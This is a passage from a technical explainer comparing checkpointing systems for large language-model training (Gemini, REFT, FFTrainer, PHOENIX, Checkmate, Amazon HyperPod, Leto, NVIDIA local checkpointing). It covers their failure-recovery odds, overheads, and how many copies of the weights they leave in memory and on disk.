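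If each shard has two copies and two of 16 machines fail, 8 of the 120 possible pairs of failed machines would destroy both copies of a shard, so the chance of recovery is 93.3 percent. On the reference job's 128 machines, 64 of 8,128 pairs would do so, and the chance is 99.2 percent. For two copies and two failures, the formula simplifies to 1 − 1/(*N* − 1), because once one machine has failed, only one of the other *N* − 1 machines holds the second copy of its shard.

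| Machines | Simultaneous failures | Group placement | Ring placement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 16 | 2 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| 16 | 3 | 80.0% | 62.9% |
| 128 | 2 | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| 128 | 3 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The ring figures for three failures come from a direct count. The Gemini paper implies 60 percent for 16 machines, apparently because it double-counts the cases where three neighbors fail together. At the scale of the reference job, where the second copy is placed matters much less than having one.

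These percentages apply only once several machines have failed together. *FFTrainer* (2025), which describes a later recovery system, also accounts for how often machines fail. It estimates that Gemini with two copies has a 99.94 percent chance of being able to recover from memory over 12 hours on 800 machines, and 99.86 percent on 2,000. This estimate treats all failures within the 12 hours as simultaneous, so it is too low for a job that replaces broken machines within minutes.

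Both calculations also assume that machines fail independently, which is less realistic. Gemini's placement algorithm takes only the number of machines and the number of copies as input, and it groups machines with consecutive numbers. In the worst case, with racks of two machines like Meta's, each group would occupy a single rack, and a rack failure would destroy every in-memory copy of that group's checkpoints. Han and colleagues accordingly list Gemini as unable to recover from memory after a rack failure.

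Operators can also remove several machines on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that responds to some hangs by removing a whole group of machines, such as all the stages of one pipeline, because finding the faulty one would take too long. It therefore stores each machine's backup outside the groups that machine trains with. Gemini could get similar protection if operators numbered the machines so that partners were in different racks and pipelines.

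### How the copies share the network with training

GPUs exchange weights and gradients during every training step, and they may have to wait if checkpoint data is using the network. But the network also has idle periods while the GPUs compute. Gemini sends its copies in those periods:

1. **Measuring the idle time.** For about the first 20 steps, Gemini saves nothing and records when each transfer starts and ends. From this it calculates the average length of each idle period. In the experiments, these lengths varied by less than 10 percent from step to step.
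2. **Cutting up the checkpoint.** Gemini plans which chunks to send in each idle period. It estimates the time for a chunk as a fixed start-up time plus the chunk's size divided by the network speed, and leaves a safety margin in case an idle period turns out shorter than usual.
3. **Sending a chunk.** The sending GPU transfers the chunk directly to a GPU on the peer machine, which has a small buffer reserved for this purpose.
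4. **Moving it to host memory.** The receiving GPU copies the chunk to its machine's host memory, and the buffer is free again.

Each machine also copies its own shard from GPU memory to its host memory. Gemini splits this copy into chunks too, and transfers them while the network is busy with training traffic so they do not compete with the chunks arriving from peers.

The receiving buffer has to be small because training leaves little GPU memory free. In the largest test, each GPU had 9.4 GB to save but only a few hundred megabytes to spare. Gemini reserves 128 MB and divides it into four parts of 32 MB, so a full checkpoint arrives in about 300 chunks per GPU. While one chunk is being copied to host memory, another part of the buffer can receive the next. With a single buffer, the sender would have to wait after every chunk for about as long as the transfer took, because copying to host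 memory is about as fast as the network.

Wang and colleagues tested what each part of the design contributes by training a 40-billion-parameter model on 16 machines with V100 GPUs:

| How the job sends the checkpoint | Effect on step time |
| --- | --- |
| All at once, at the start of the step | 10.1% longer |
| One large chunk per idle period | GPUs run out of memory |
| Small chunks, one 128 MB buffer | 3.5% longer |
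| Small chunks, four 32 MB buffers | almost none |

If the idle periods are too short for the whole checkpoint, Gemini sends the rest at the end of the step, and the weight update has to wait. The job can save less often to spread out this cost. Leaving aside start-up times and the safety margin, saving at every step is free only if

(*m* − 1) × shard size / network speed ≤ idle network time per step

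For the reference job, with 44.3 GB per machine and a 400 Gbps network, the left side is 0.9 seconds with two copies and 1.8 seconds with three.

### What happens after a failure

A small program on each machine, called a worker agent, regularly reports the machine's health to a shared database. One machine also runs a root agent, which reads the reports and directs the recovery after a failure. The recovery steps depend on what the failure destroyed. If the root agent's machine fails, another machine takes over the role.

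After a software failure, every machine reloads its shard from its own memory, and no checkpoint data has to cross the network.

After a machine failure, the root agent requests a replacement from the cloud provider, or uses a standby machine if the operators have reserved one. The new machine takes the failed machine's place and fetches that machine's shard from a surviving member of its group. If machines 2 and 4 fail in the four-machine example, machine 2's replacement gets its shard from machine 1, and machine 4's replacement gets its shard from machine 3. The surviving machines load their own copies.

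If all the machines in a group fail, some shards no longer exist in memory, and the job has to go back to the last checkpoint in remote storage. The surviving machines cannot use their newer copies, because all the shards must come from the same training step. Gemini's experiments saved to remote storage every three hours, so the job loses far more training in this kind of failure than in the others.

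### The 2023 experiments

The main tests used 16 Amazon machines, each with eight A100 GPUs and a 400 Gbps network connection, to train three older language models, GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, enlarged to 100 billion parameters. A second set of tests used 16 machines with V100 GPUs and a 100 Gbps network to train models of 10 to 40 billion parameters. Both sets of tests used ZeRO stage 3.

Gemini was compared with two methods that saved only to remote storage, at a total speed of 20 Gbps. One saved every three hours, as BLOOM's developers did. The other saved as often as the storage allowed, which was every eight or nine steps.

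Gemini saved a checkpoint of the 100-billion-parameter GPT-2 model at every training step, 8 times as often as the faster comparison method and more than 170 times as often as the slower one. Each save took less than 3 seconds of a 62-second step and did not measurably slow training.

After a software failure, Gemini wasted an average of 93 seconds, or one and a half training steps, counting both lost training and retrieval. If a machine had to be replaced, fetching its shard added less than 3 seconds. The faster comparison method wasted about 20 minutes per failure, more than 13 times as much. But if both machines in a group failed, Gemini did no better than the method that saved every three hours, which wasted well over an hour and a half on average.

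The thirteenfold improvement excludes most of the time it takes to restart a job. After a failure, Gemini needed 15 seconds to detect it, 162 seconds to turn the copies in memory into files that PyTorch could load, and 253 seconds to warm up the restarted job. If a machine had failed, getting a replacement took another 4 to 7 minutes. The total was about 7 minutes for a software failure and 12 for a machine failure. If the comparison method needed the same time for detection and warm-up, a software failure would interrupt useful training for about 9 minutes with Gemini and 25 without it, so the improvement would be closer to threefold. *FFTrainer* measured a similar delay of 994 seconds for Gemini in a test with a 13-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, including 813 seconds to create the software environment and install its dependencies.

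Gemini also serializes data only after a failure, so it avoids pausing normal training to do so. The frequent-checkpointing method it was compared with paused for about 81 seconds per save to serialize data, which took up 14.5 percent of the training time even without failures. In a simulation of 1,000 machines, with 1.5 percent failing each day, a job using Gemini spent about 91 percent of its time on useful training.

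Some of Gemini's gains would be smaller today because the remote storage in the comparison was slow. Gemini saved up to 250 times as fast as the comparison methods. Storage would have needed a speed of 6.4 Tbps, or 800 GB/s, to match it, and the fastest system in the 2026 storage benchmark exceeds that. But Gemini's speed grows with the number of machines because each one adds a network connection, so for the reference job it would still be several times as fast as that system.

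Independent reviewers for the conference where the paper appeared reran a smaller version of the experiments on four machines with 32 V100 GPUs. According to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*, they reproduced the results that this setup could test. The code was public during the review but offline by the time the reviewers wrote their summary.

### When copying to peers slows training

Large models usually train with a combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, as the reference job does. Gemini's 2023 experiments did not test this combination, and several later teams found that its method could add high overhead outside its original setting.

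Wang, Kang and colleagues (2023) report the most extreme result in *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing*, which presents a competing system, REFT. When they trained synthetic Llama 2 models on 8 to 32 AMD MI250X GPUs, copying checkpoints to peer machines took up to 6.63 times as long as a training step. They give two reasons: pipeline and data parallelism already use the network heavily, which leaves less idle time, and with plain data parallelism or ZeRO stage 1, several machines hold the same data, so each has more to send than under stage 3.

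Removing duplicates before sending would help with the second problem. At 400 Gbps, each machine in the reference job would take 0.9 seconds to send only its shard. If it sent everything its GPUs hold, it would transfer 88.6 GB, twice the size of its shard, in 1.8 seconds. With plain data parallelism, it would transfer 354 GB, eight times the shard, in 7.1 seconds. The test therefore shows that copying to peers can overwhelm a small job under mixed parallelism, but the factor of 6.63 may not apply to a larger job that sends each piece only once.

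ByteDance measured a smaller overhead in much larger tests. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* compares ByteDance's system with Gemini's method under mixed parallelism and ZeRO stage 1, with a checkpoint saved at every step. Each machine had 16 L20 GPUs.

| Model | Machines | Pause per save with Gemini's method | Training efficiency kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion parameters | 128 | 1.84 s | 70% |
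| 70 billion parameters | 256 | 1.69 s | 72% |
| 256 billion parameters | 512 | 0.22 s | 96% |
| 256 billion parameters | 1,024 | 0.18 s | 97% |

Gemini can slow training when steps are short, even without mixed parallelism. In *Checkmate*, Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini slowed training by up to 3.47 times when it saved at every step. They used 12 machines with A100 GPUs and a 100 Gbps network, and their models had at most 6.7 billion parameters, so steps were short and left little time to send a checkpoint. Part of the slowdown may come from ZeRO stage 3, which Gemini used and the other systems in the test did not. *LayerCheck* (2026) reports that its method, which saves less data each time, trained a 7-billion-parameter model 3.76 times as fast as Gemini did.

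Saving less often avoids much of the slowdown. In *FFTrainer*'s tests on 128 RTX 4090 GPUs, Gemini saved once a minute, or every one to six steps, and training slowed very little. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a system with a different design that saves to memory at every step, and reports no consistent slowdown across six mixed-parallelism layouts on 16 GPUs.

Most of these comparisons come from teams promoting their own systems, and some of those teams may have had to write their own version of Gemini. Their results are still consistent with the condition in the original paper. In the 2023 test, each step took 62 seconds and checkpointing needed less than 3 seconds of network time, which left far more room than a small model would have with a step of a second or two.

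### How many copies Gemini leaves

Gemini keeps *m* complete copies of each saved version in host memory, spread over all the machines, so each machine holds *m* of the *N* shards. With two copies, each machine in the reference job holds a 64th of the training state, or 88.6 GB. A complete copy can be assembled from 64 of the 128 machines, using one from each pair.

According to the paper, Gemini also keeps two versions in host memory, with one buffer for the latest completed checkpoint and another for the checkpoint in progress. This prevents a failure during a save from destroying the only usable version, but it doubles the memory needed. For the reference job with two copies, that comes to 177 GB per machine, about 15 percent of the host memory on the Amazon machines in the main tests.

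If the two buffers simply take turns, the one waiting for the next save still contains the previous checkpoint. Each completed checkpoint is then the restart point for one save interval and is completely overwritten after two. In the 62-second test, those times would be about one minute and two minutes. The paper does not mention erasing old data.

| Where | Complete sets | Reference job, *m* = 2 | How long a version stays |
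| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host memory, latest committed version | *m* | 2 | One save interval as the restart point |
| Host memory, other buffer | up to *m* | up to 2 | Until the next save overwrites it |
| Remote storage | 1 more per save | 1 more every three hours, at the rate in the tests | Until someone deletes it |

Gemini's users manage the copies in remote storage, and Gemini has no rule for deleting them. Amazon now sells a service that similarly divides checkpoints between memory and remote storage. AWS's *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025) describes saving checkpoints frequently to host memory and periodically to S3, Amazon's object store.

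A failure can temporarily change the count. Before a restart, the worker agents serialize the copies in memory, which can add up to *m* more sets. If the reference job loses one pair of machines, the other 126 machines still hold 98 percent of the newest training state. The job cannot restart from this partial state, but the weights in it remain readable until the machines overwrite or clear that memory.

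## Can a job recover quickly while holding fewer copies?

Gemini keeps two copies of each shard, which uses 177 GB of host memory on every machine of the reference job. Later systems are designed to give similar protection with less saved data. Some replace the second copy with something smaller or leave out data that other machines already hold. Others keep the checkpoint on separate machines or recover from the working state in GPU memory.

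How much copying a job can skip depends on how it divides the training state. With plain data parallelism, any of the reference job's eight replicas could restore any other. Under ZeRO stage 1, which the reference job uses, a replica can restore only the 16-bit weights of another. If a machine fails, its part of the 32-bit master weights and moments is lost unless the job has copied it elsewhere.

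### REFT: parity blocks instead of a second copy

REFT, which Wang and colleagues (a different team from Gemini's) built for mixed parallelism, can protect a checkpoint with erasure coding. It uses XOR, which gives 1 at each bit position where the number of ones is odd and 0 elsewhere. The XOR of 0110, 1011 and 0001 is 1100, which is stored as the parity block. If 1011 is lost, the XOR of 0110, 0001 and 1100 recovers it.

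Suppose four machines hold the same 12 GB of training state. Each saves a different quarter, 3 GB, in three blocks of 1 GB. Each machine also stores one parity block that combines a block from each of the others. One possible arrangement is:

| Machine | Its own blocks | Its parity block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | a1, a2, a3 | b1 XOR c1 XOR d1 |
| B | b1, b2, b3 | a1 XOR c2 XOR d2 |
| C | c1, c2, c3 | a2 XOR b2 XOR d3 |
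| D | d1, d2, d3 | a3 XOR b3 XOR c3 |

If machine A fails, the job recovers a1 by combining B's parity block with c2 and d2. It recovers a2 and a3 in the same way, using the parity blocks on C and D. Each machine stores 4 GB, compared with 6 GB if it held a second full copy. In a group of *d* machines, parity adds 1/(*d* − 1) of a set to each machine, so each machine in a group of eight stores 1.14 sets instead of 2.

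The machines all hold the same state, so each can compute its parity block from its own GPU memory while the GPUs are idle, without exchanging data with the others. Gemini rejects erasure coding partly because of the computation it needs, but in REFT's tests on V100 and A100 GPUs, the encoding ran 12 to 15 times as fast as the copy to host memory.

Parity makes the saved state more fragile. Gemini loses a shard only if both machines in a pair fail, while REFT loses data if any two machines in the same parity group fail. In the reference job, 448 of the 8,128 pairs of machines share a parity group of eight, while only 64 would be Gemini pairs. If two machines failed at once, the chance of recovering from memory would be 94.5 percent with REFT and 99.2 percent with Gemini.

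A bigger limitation is that this method works only for data that several machines already share. Under ZeRO stage 1, no other machine has the optimizer data from which to compute a parity block. REFT therefore keeps a second copy of a peer machine's optimizer data in host memory and updates it there, using the CPU and the gradients from each training step. For the reference job, one saved version would need this much host memory per machine:

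| How the job divides its state | Two full copies | REFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain data parallelism | 88.6 GB | 50.6 GB |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 88.6 GB | 83.2 GB |

So the saving is 43 percent in one case and 6 percent in the other. REFT also keeps at least one completed snapshot alongside the one in progress. Wang and colleagues put its peak host memory use at up to three times the size of the weights and optimizer data. After a crash, REFT writes the latest snapshot to an in-memory file system, which can temporarily add another copy.

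In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 128 V100 GPUs, loading a checkpoint took 0.75 seconds with parity and 0.84 seconds with second copies, versus 9.27 seconds from a network file system. That model is small by current standards, so a test with a 34-billion-parameter model on 512 AMD GPUs with ZeRO stage 1 is more relevant. In that test, protecting the optimizer data lengthened each step from 6.59 to 6.63 seconds.

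### FFTrainer: saving only what the replicas do not share

*FFTrainer* (December 2025) describes a simpler way to save less. When a job starts, a component called the checkpoint razor reads the job's configuration to find which data exists on only one machine. If the job has more than one replica, the razor leaves out the 16-bit weights. If the replicas also duplicate the optimizer data, it leaves that out too, and nothing remains to save. Under ZeRO stage 1, the checkpoint holds 12 bytes per parameter, which appear to include the 32-bit master weights.

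At every training step in FFTrainer, each machine copies its optimizer data to its own host memory and sends it to the next machine in a ring of machines that train the same part of the model. When a machine fails, the survivors write out the 16-bit weights before they restart. Only one replica does this, so a failure adds one set of 16-bit weights. FFTrainer keeps two recent versions of the optimizer data because a failure can interrupt machines one step apart, and they must all resume from the same step.

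When training LLaMA3-8B on 128 RTX 4090 GPUs, FFTrainer used 19 percent as much host memory as Gemini and 38 percent as much as Megatron, NVIDIA's training library. Both percentages match the number of bytes stored for each parameter on a GPU. With four replicas, two copies of the divided optimizer data take 6 bytes. That is 38 percent of the 16 bytes that a full, undivided state takes by *FFTrainer*'s count, and 19 percent of the 32 bytes that Gemini's two copies take. The comparison thus seems to assume that Gemini stores the same data separately for all four replicas.

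A job that removes duplicates before saving would gain much less. In the reference job, two copies of the optimizer data take up 76 GB per machine, 14 percent less than the 88.6 GB for two copies of the complete shard. That saving could disappear if FFTrainer kept both recent versions on both machines. The description allows this, but the measured memory use fits two copies better than four.

FFTrainer cannot recover from memory if a machine and the next one in its ring fail together, or if all the machines that hold the same part of the model fail. As a fallback, it saves a conventional full checkpoint at long intervals, such as every 500 steps.

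In normal operation, saving at every step slowed training by less than 3 percent. *FFTrainer* gives a condition for hiding the transfer entirely behind the computation:

tokens per replica per step × network speed / (2 × GPU speed) ≥ 1

Model size cancels out because the computation and the data to send both grow in proportion to it. A GPU that performs 400 trillion operations per second and has its own 400 Gbps connection would need about 16,000 tokens per step, or two sequences of 8,192 tokens. This condition leaves out the division of optimizer data among replicas, so the true requirement is lower.

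Recovery took 29 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on the same GPUs, compared with 994 seconds for Gemini. But 806 of the 965 seconds saved came from preparing the software environment in advance, which any checkpointing system could do. Restoring the network connections and the training state took 16 seconds instead of 166.

### PHOENIX: less to send, more to store

*PHOENIX* (July 2026) also sends only the optimizer data to a peer machine, but it saves much more locally. At every step, each GPU's process copies its whole state, including the 16-bit weights that other replicas also hold, to its machine's host memory. The machine can then recover from a brief GPU error without using the network. If the machine itself fails, a spare gets the 16-bit weights from a healthy replica and the optimizer data from the peer.

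Both kinds of copy use two alternating buffers, as in Gemini, so the job keeps a committed version while it writes the next one. Because PHOENIX saves at every step, each version lasts about two steps before the job completely overwrites it. If the peer does not yet have a complete copy when the optimizer is ready to change the weights, training waits.

In the reference job, the local buffers would take 177 GB per machine and the peer buffers another 76 GB. The total, 253 GB, is 43 percent more than Gemini needs. Host memory would contain eight committed sets of 16-bit weights and up to eight more in progress. The 16 machines of a single replica would together hold a complete 16-bit set, whereas assembling one from Gemini's copies takes at least 64 machines.

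The number of 32-bit sets is less certain because *PHOENIX* defines optimizer data in two ways. One definition includes only the two moments, and the other adds the 32-bit master weights. The difference did not matter in most of the experiments, which used 32-bit numbers throughout, but in a mixed-precision job it determines whether the peer machine holds any weights.

By default, PHOENIX can replace any one failed machine. If a machine and its peer fail during the same step, it cannot restore their shared part of the optimizer data. Users can add more peers, but each one requires storing another set of optimizer data. *PHOENIX* estimates the risk of losing data to rack failures over 100,000 steps at 12.8 percent with one peer and about 0.001 percent with two. That estimate assumes every rack fails about once every 56 hours, so the real risk with one peer should be far lower.

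The design does not cover software bugs, numerical errors or silent data corruption. Saving more often does not help, because within two steps the bad values have replaced every good copy in memory. The job then needs an older checkpoint from storage.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing a machine with PHOENIX took 17.1 seconds on 32 A100 GPUs and 29.8 seconds on 512. Restarting from a stored checkpoint took an average of 150 seconds. PHOENIX spent most of its recovery time rebuilding the connections between GPUs and only a small part restoring the state. Training a 65-billion-parameter model on 64 newer GPUs took 7.3 seconds per step with or without saving the state.

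### Checkmate: a checkpoint built from gradients

Checkmate avoids copying the training state out of the GPUs after the start of the job. Bhardwaj and colleagues make use of the fact that the old weights, the optimizer data and the new gradients together determine the new weights. In data-parallel training, the gradients already cross the network at every step, so a separate group of machines can receive them and make the same updates:

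1. The training machines mark the final, combined gradients so that each piece carries a mark exactly once per step.
2. Programmable network switches send the marked data to its normal destination and a duplicate to CPU machines called shadow nodes.
3. The shadow nodes match the gradients to the right parts of the model.
4. They run the optimizer on their own copies of the weights and moments.

The shadow nodes hold the saved state. The switches only pass on gradients, and the training machines need no checkpoint in host memory. The shadow nodes update the state in place, so they normally hold one complete copy, never more than about a step behind the GPUs.

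For Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that Checkmate would need at most 128 shadow nodes, each responsible for about 3 billion parameters. A 6.7-billion-parameter model needed only one, which held all the weights. When the checkpoint is spread over several nodes, Checkmate combines the parts during recovery.

Checkmate keeps only one copy of the checkpoint. If a shadow node failed just before the job had to restart, the missing part would have to come from a surviving replica or from an older checkpoint. Lost gradients would also make the checkpoint wrong, so the network has to deliver every marked packet. The shadow nodes connect to the switches in the training racks, so a failed switch could cut off a training machine and its saved state at the same time.

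The lack of ZeRO support is a more immediate problem for the reference job. Checkmate's prototype is designed for GPUs that exchange complete gradients and then update complete copies of the weights, and Bhardwaj and colleagues leave ZeRO to future work. Checkmate would reduce the host memory the job uses for checkpoints, but without ZeRO the job would keep eight sets of 32-bit master weights in GPU memory instead of one.

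In the 12-machine tests that showed Gemini's slowdown, Checkmate used up to four shadow nodes. It saved a checkpoint at every step and trained as fast as a job that saved no checkpoints. To check the saved state, the team trained an image model for 500 steps and restored it from the shadow node every second step. The training error exactly matched that of an uninterrupted run throughout.

The savings for the 405-billion-parameter model come from a calculation. Over 54 days, Checkmate would reduce wasted GPU time from over 300,000 hours, with ordinary checkpoints at the best interval, to 4,367 hours. The ordinary checkpoints would waste only about 1.4 percent of the run's 21 million GPU-hours, and the estimate assumes that each of them stops training for 1.2 seconds. The background methods described earlier can pause training for less time, which would reduce Checkmate's advantage.

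### Recovery from live replicas

If another replica has the same state in GPU memory, a job can copy it from there after a failure. Google described this kind of recovery in its 2023 report on the Gemini models. Google kept redundant copies of the model state in memory and restored failed parts from an intact replica. The largest job spent 97 percent of its time on useful training, up from 85 percent under Google's earlier practice on other models, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra copies. Google did not report how many copies it kept or whether they were in host memory or accelerator memory.

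In December 2025, Amazon released a similar feature, called checkpointless training, for its HyperPod service. According to AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training*, the job must keep at least two complete copies of the optimizer data. The replicas form groups, and each group divides one copy among its members.

How a job recovers depends on when the failure happens. If the GPUs are computing gradients, the job returns to the start of the step and healthy replicas send their state to the machines that need it. If the optimizer is already changing the weights, the healthy replicas finish the update and then send the new values. In both cases the job loses at most one step.

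The extra copy takes up GPU memory, which is scarcer than host memory. According to AWS, each additional copy takes roughly as much memory as one checkpoint. For the reference job, a second set of master weights and moments takes 4.86 TB, or 4.75 GB per GPU. The number of 16-bit sets stays at eight, while the number of 32-bit sets rises from one to two.

With two groups, each part of the optimizer data is on exactly two machines. If both fail, the job cannot recover from GPU memory, and Amazon's software loads a checkpoint from storage instead. The reference job has 64 such pairs of machines, the same number as with Gemini. A power cut across the whole cluster would also require loading a checkpoint from storage, so a checkpointless job still needs to save checkpoints there.

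The software includes a component called CheckpointManager, which saves a checkpoint in memory at the end of a batch or while handling an error. Users can move this checkpoint from GPU memory to host memory if the GPUs do not have enough room. "Checkpointless" thus means that recovery normally avoids reading files from storage, although the job still depends on extra copies of its state.

According to AWS's *Special considerations*, customers cannot currently combine this feature with Amazon's tiered service, which keeps checkpoints in host memory and remote storage. They have to choose between an additional set of training state in GPU memory and the tiered service's copies.

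### Leto: keeping the state after a process crashes

The designs so far assume that the contents of GPU memory are lost when a process fails. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) looks at failures that stop the training software but leave the hardware usable, such as a contained memory error or a temporary network fault. In these cases, the newest weights could still be in GPU memory if another program owned that memory.

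Leto runs such a program on each machine. It allocates the memory for the weights and optimizer data and lends it to the training process. A standby process waits on the same GPUs with most of its preparation done. After a crash, the standby process attaches to the existing state and continues training. If the failure interrupted the optimizer, Leto restores the small block the optimizer was changing and then finishes the update, so Leto does not need a full copy from before the step.

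A memory error can still destroy part of the state. To repair it, Leto keeps parity data in host memory. Its parity code is more general than REFT's and can replace several missing pieces. Leto stores 16 parity pages for every 1,024 pages of GPU memory, plus one page that protects the parity itself. This adds 1.7 percent, or about 1.5 GB per machine in the reference job, which is far too little to rebuild the weights without the data in the GPUs.

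Kim and colleagues tested Leto on five models with up to 64 A100 GPUs in use and one software-level failure every 10 minutes. Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpointing system for each model. In the largest test, with a 49-billion-parameter model, Leto recovered in 19 seconds, compared with 88 seconds for an improved version of Gemini. Most of the difference came from not repeating lost training steps.

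It is uncertain how often Leto would help. Kim and colleagues cite one report in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and another in which it could resolve 73 percent. If the hardware fails, Leto has to rely on a system such as Gemini, or on a method that saves a checkpoint from surviving replicas after the failure. Leto therefore reduces how often a job needs its saved copies, but it doesn't remove any of them.

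With Leto, fewer failures require a checkpoint, so the job can save less often. In the 49-billion-parameter test, the best interval between saves grew from 11 steps to 32, so each saved version would stay in host memory for about three times as many steps. The working weights also remain after the training process ends, which adds a new place to look for them after a crash.

### Counting rules

The table lists the most weight sets that each design adds to the reference job's normal working state, including any version in progress. In the formulas, *d* is the number of data-parallel replicas (8), *m* is the number of copies in Gemini (2), *k* is the number of peers in PHOENIX (1), and *g* is the number of complete copies of the optimizer data in Amazon's system (2). The added sets are in host memory unless the table lists another location.

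| Design | 16-bit sets | 32-bit sets | Largest share of a set on one machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, for comparison | 2*m* = 4 | 2*m* = 4 | 1/64 |
| REFT with ZeRO stage 1 | 2 × (1 + 1/(*d* − 1)) = 2.3 | 4 | 1/64 |
| FFTrainer | 0, or 1 after a failure | 2, possibly 4 | 1/64 of a 32-bit set; 1/16 of the 16-bit set after a failure |
| PHOENIX | 2*d* = 16 | 2 × (1 + *k*) = 4, or 2 if peers receive only the moments | 1/16 |
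| Checkmate, without ZeRO | 1 on shadow nodes | 1 on shadow nodes and *d* − 1 = 7 in GPU memory | 1/128 with 128 shadow nodes; 1/16 in GPU memory |
| Amazon's checkpointless training | 0 | *g* − 1 = 1 in GPU memory | 1/64 |
| Leto | 0 | 0 | Only parity data |

Amazon's figures leave out the checkpoint CheckpointManager saves in memory, and Leto's leave out the separate checkpointing system it needs for hardware failures. Each full checkpoint a job writes to storage as a fallback adds one set of each kind until someone deletes it.

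## What stays on the training machines' own disks?

GPU machines usually have several local solid-state drives (SSDs), connected through NVMe, a fast interface for flash storage. A checkpoint on these drives can survive a power cut that erases every copy in host memory, but it can also remain there when the machine is reassigned to another job or sent for repair.

Local drives are slower than memory, but each machine adds its own, so their combined speed grows with the number of machines. *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024) used machines whose eight drives could together write up to 24.8 GB per second. With the same drives, the 128 machines of the reference job could write up to 3.2 TB per second, more than Meta's remote storage for Llama 3.

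| Where each machine writes its 44.3 GB shard | Speed per machine | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host memory, its own or a peer's | 50 GB/s | 0.9 s |
| Local NVMe drives | 24.8 GB/s | 1.8 s |
| Meta's remote storage, shared by 128 machines | 15.6 GB/s | 2.8 s |
| Best remote storage in the 2026 benchmark, shared by 128 machines | 7.4 GB/s | 6.0 s |

A RAM disk is a part of host memory that the operating system presents as a disk. Some systems, including Google's, use one as their fastest tier. Programs create files there as they would on an SSD, but the files disappear when the machine reboots or loses power. Unlike a staged copy in a program's own memory, the files remain after the program crashes or exits.

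A directory's name does not always show which kind of disk holds it. On some Linux systems /tmp is a RAM disk, and on others it is on an SSD. If swap is enabled, Linux can also move the contents of its usual kind of RAM disk to a real drive when memory runs short.

### How NVIDIA's software saves locally

NVIDIA's Resiliency Extension is an add-on for PyTorch training jobs. According to NVIDIA's *Local Checkpointing*, users choose whether it saves to SSDs or RAM disks and whether it also copies checkpoints to other machines. A save works like this:

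1. Each process takes its part of the training state. If replication is on, it exchanges parts with the other processes in its group.
2. It writes each part to a file in its own directory. The file name includes the training step, the number of the process the part came from, and the word "dirty".
3. When a file is complete, the process removes "dirty" from its name.
4. After the whole save succeeds, each process deletes its files from earlier steps.

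The disk needs room for at least two versions of each copy, one clean and one dirty. With two copies, that comes to 177 GB per machine in the reference job, the same amount that Gemini uses in host memory.

The saves can run in the background, but not in the long-lived saving process that NVIDIA's other tool uses. NVIDIA's *Basic usage example* switches that process off because it is incompatible with local checkpointing.

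### Which machine gets the second copy

Two settings control replication. The replication_factor is the number of processes in a group, and each process stores the parts of every process in its group. The replication_jump is the spacing between the group members' process numbers.

Suppose a job has eight processes on two machines with four GPUs each. Processes 0 to 3 run on machine A and processes 4 to 7 on machine B. With a factor of 2, the jump determines whether the copies protect against the loss of a machine:

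| Jump | Groups | Location of the two copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7 | Same machine |
| 2 | 0 and 2, 1 and 3, 4 and 6, 5 and 7 | Same machine |
| 4 | 0 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7 | Different machines |

If all eight processes ran on one machine, every jump would put both copies on it. More copies may not help either. A factor of 4 with a jump of 2 gives the groups 0, 2, 4, 6 and 1, 3, 5, 7, so each machine stores two copies of everything. The job has four complete copies but can still survive the loss of only one machine.

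NVIDIA's example program uses a jump of 4 by default, which NVIDIA describes as a demonstration value. In the reference job, where each machine runs eight processes, a jump of 4 would put both copies of every part on the same machine. A jump of 8 would pair neighboring machines. With two machines to a rack, as at Meta, a jump of 16 would pair machines in different racks, if process numbers follow the order of the racks.

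NVIDIA's *BaseCheckpointManager* may not detect that two replication partners are on the same machine. It defines an error for this case, but raises it only when a process tries to create a file that already exists. Each process writes to its own directory, so two partners on one machine would not normally trigger the error.

Users also need to check that replication is on. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing*, a guide to the training library Megatron Bridge, says that jobs on several machines replicate their local checkpoints, but its settings table lists replication as off by default. In NeMo Framework, another NVIDIA toolkit, replication starts automatically when a job uses more than one machine, according to NVIDIA's *Resiliency Features*.

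### Finding the newest checkpoint and deleting the old ones

After a restart, all the processes call `find_latest`. Each process lists the finished files in its directory, ignoring dirty ones, and the function returns the newest step for which the job still has every part.

If machine B fails in the eight-process example with a jump of 4, machine A still has all eight parts. B's replacement starts with an empty disk and gets parts 4 to 7 from A. With a jump of 1, those parts would have been only on B, so find_latest would return −1 unless the job had another complete local checkpoint. Megatron Bridge also checks shared storage, so it can fall back to an older checkpoint there. Users who write their own loading code have to add this fallback, because the simplified example in NVIDIA's usage guide starts training from the beginning when it finds no local checkpoint.

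The replication settings used when loading a checkpoint also have to match those used to save it. If a user turns replication off before loading, the software ignores the second copies on the disks and may be unable to restore a checkpoint that is complete.

Automatic cleanup normally leaves one finished version on disk. It also removes files from a failed save, and a later successful save removes any partial files that a crash left behind. But the rules in NVIDIA's source code have gaps:

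- **Rollbacks.** Cleanup deletes only files with a lower step number than the new save. If the operators roll training back from step 1,000 to step 800, any files from step 1,000 that they leave on the disks stay there until the job saves a later step.
- **Renumbered processes.** Each process cleans only its own numbered directory. If process 5 moves to another machine after a restart, its old directory can stay behind.
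- **Other jobs.** A cluster administrator can give all jobs the same main directory, and users can set a session name to keep their files apart. A new job with a different session name does not remove the previous job's files.

The code also sets no special permissions on its directories or files. With common Linux settings, other user accounts on the same machine could read them.

When a program deletes a file, the operating system removes the file's name and marks its space as free, but the drive may keep the old data until it reuses or erases that space. Until then, someone with the drive might be able to recover the data if the operator had not encrypted it.

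### FastPersist: writing straight to the drives

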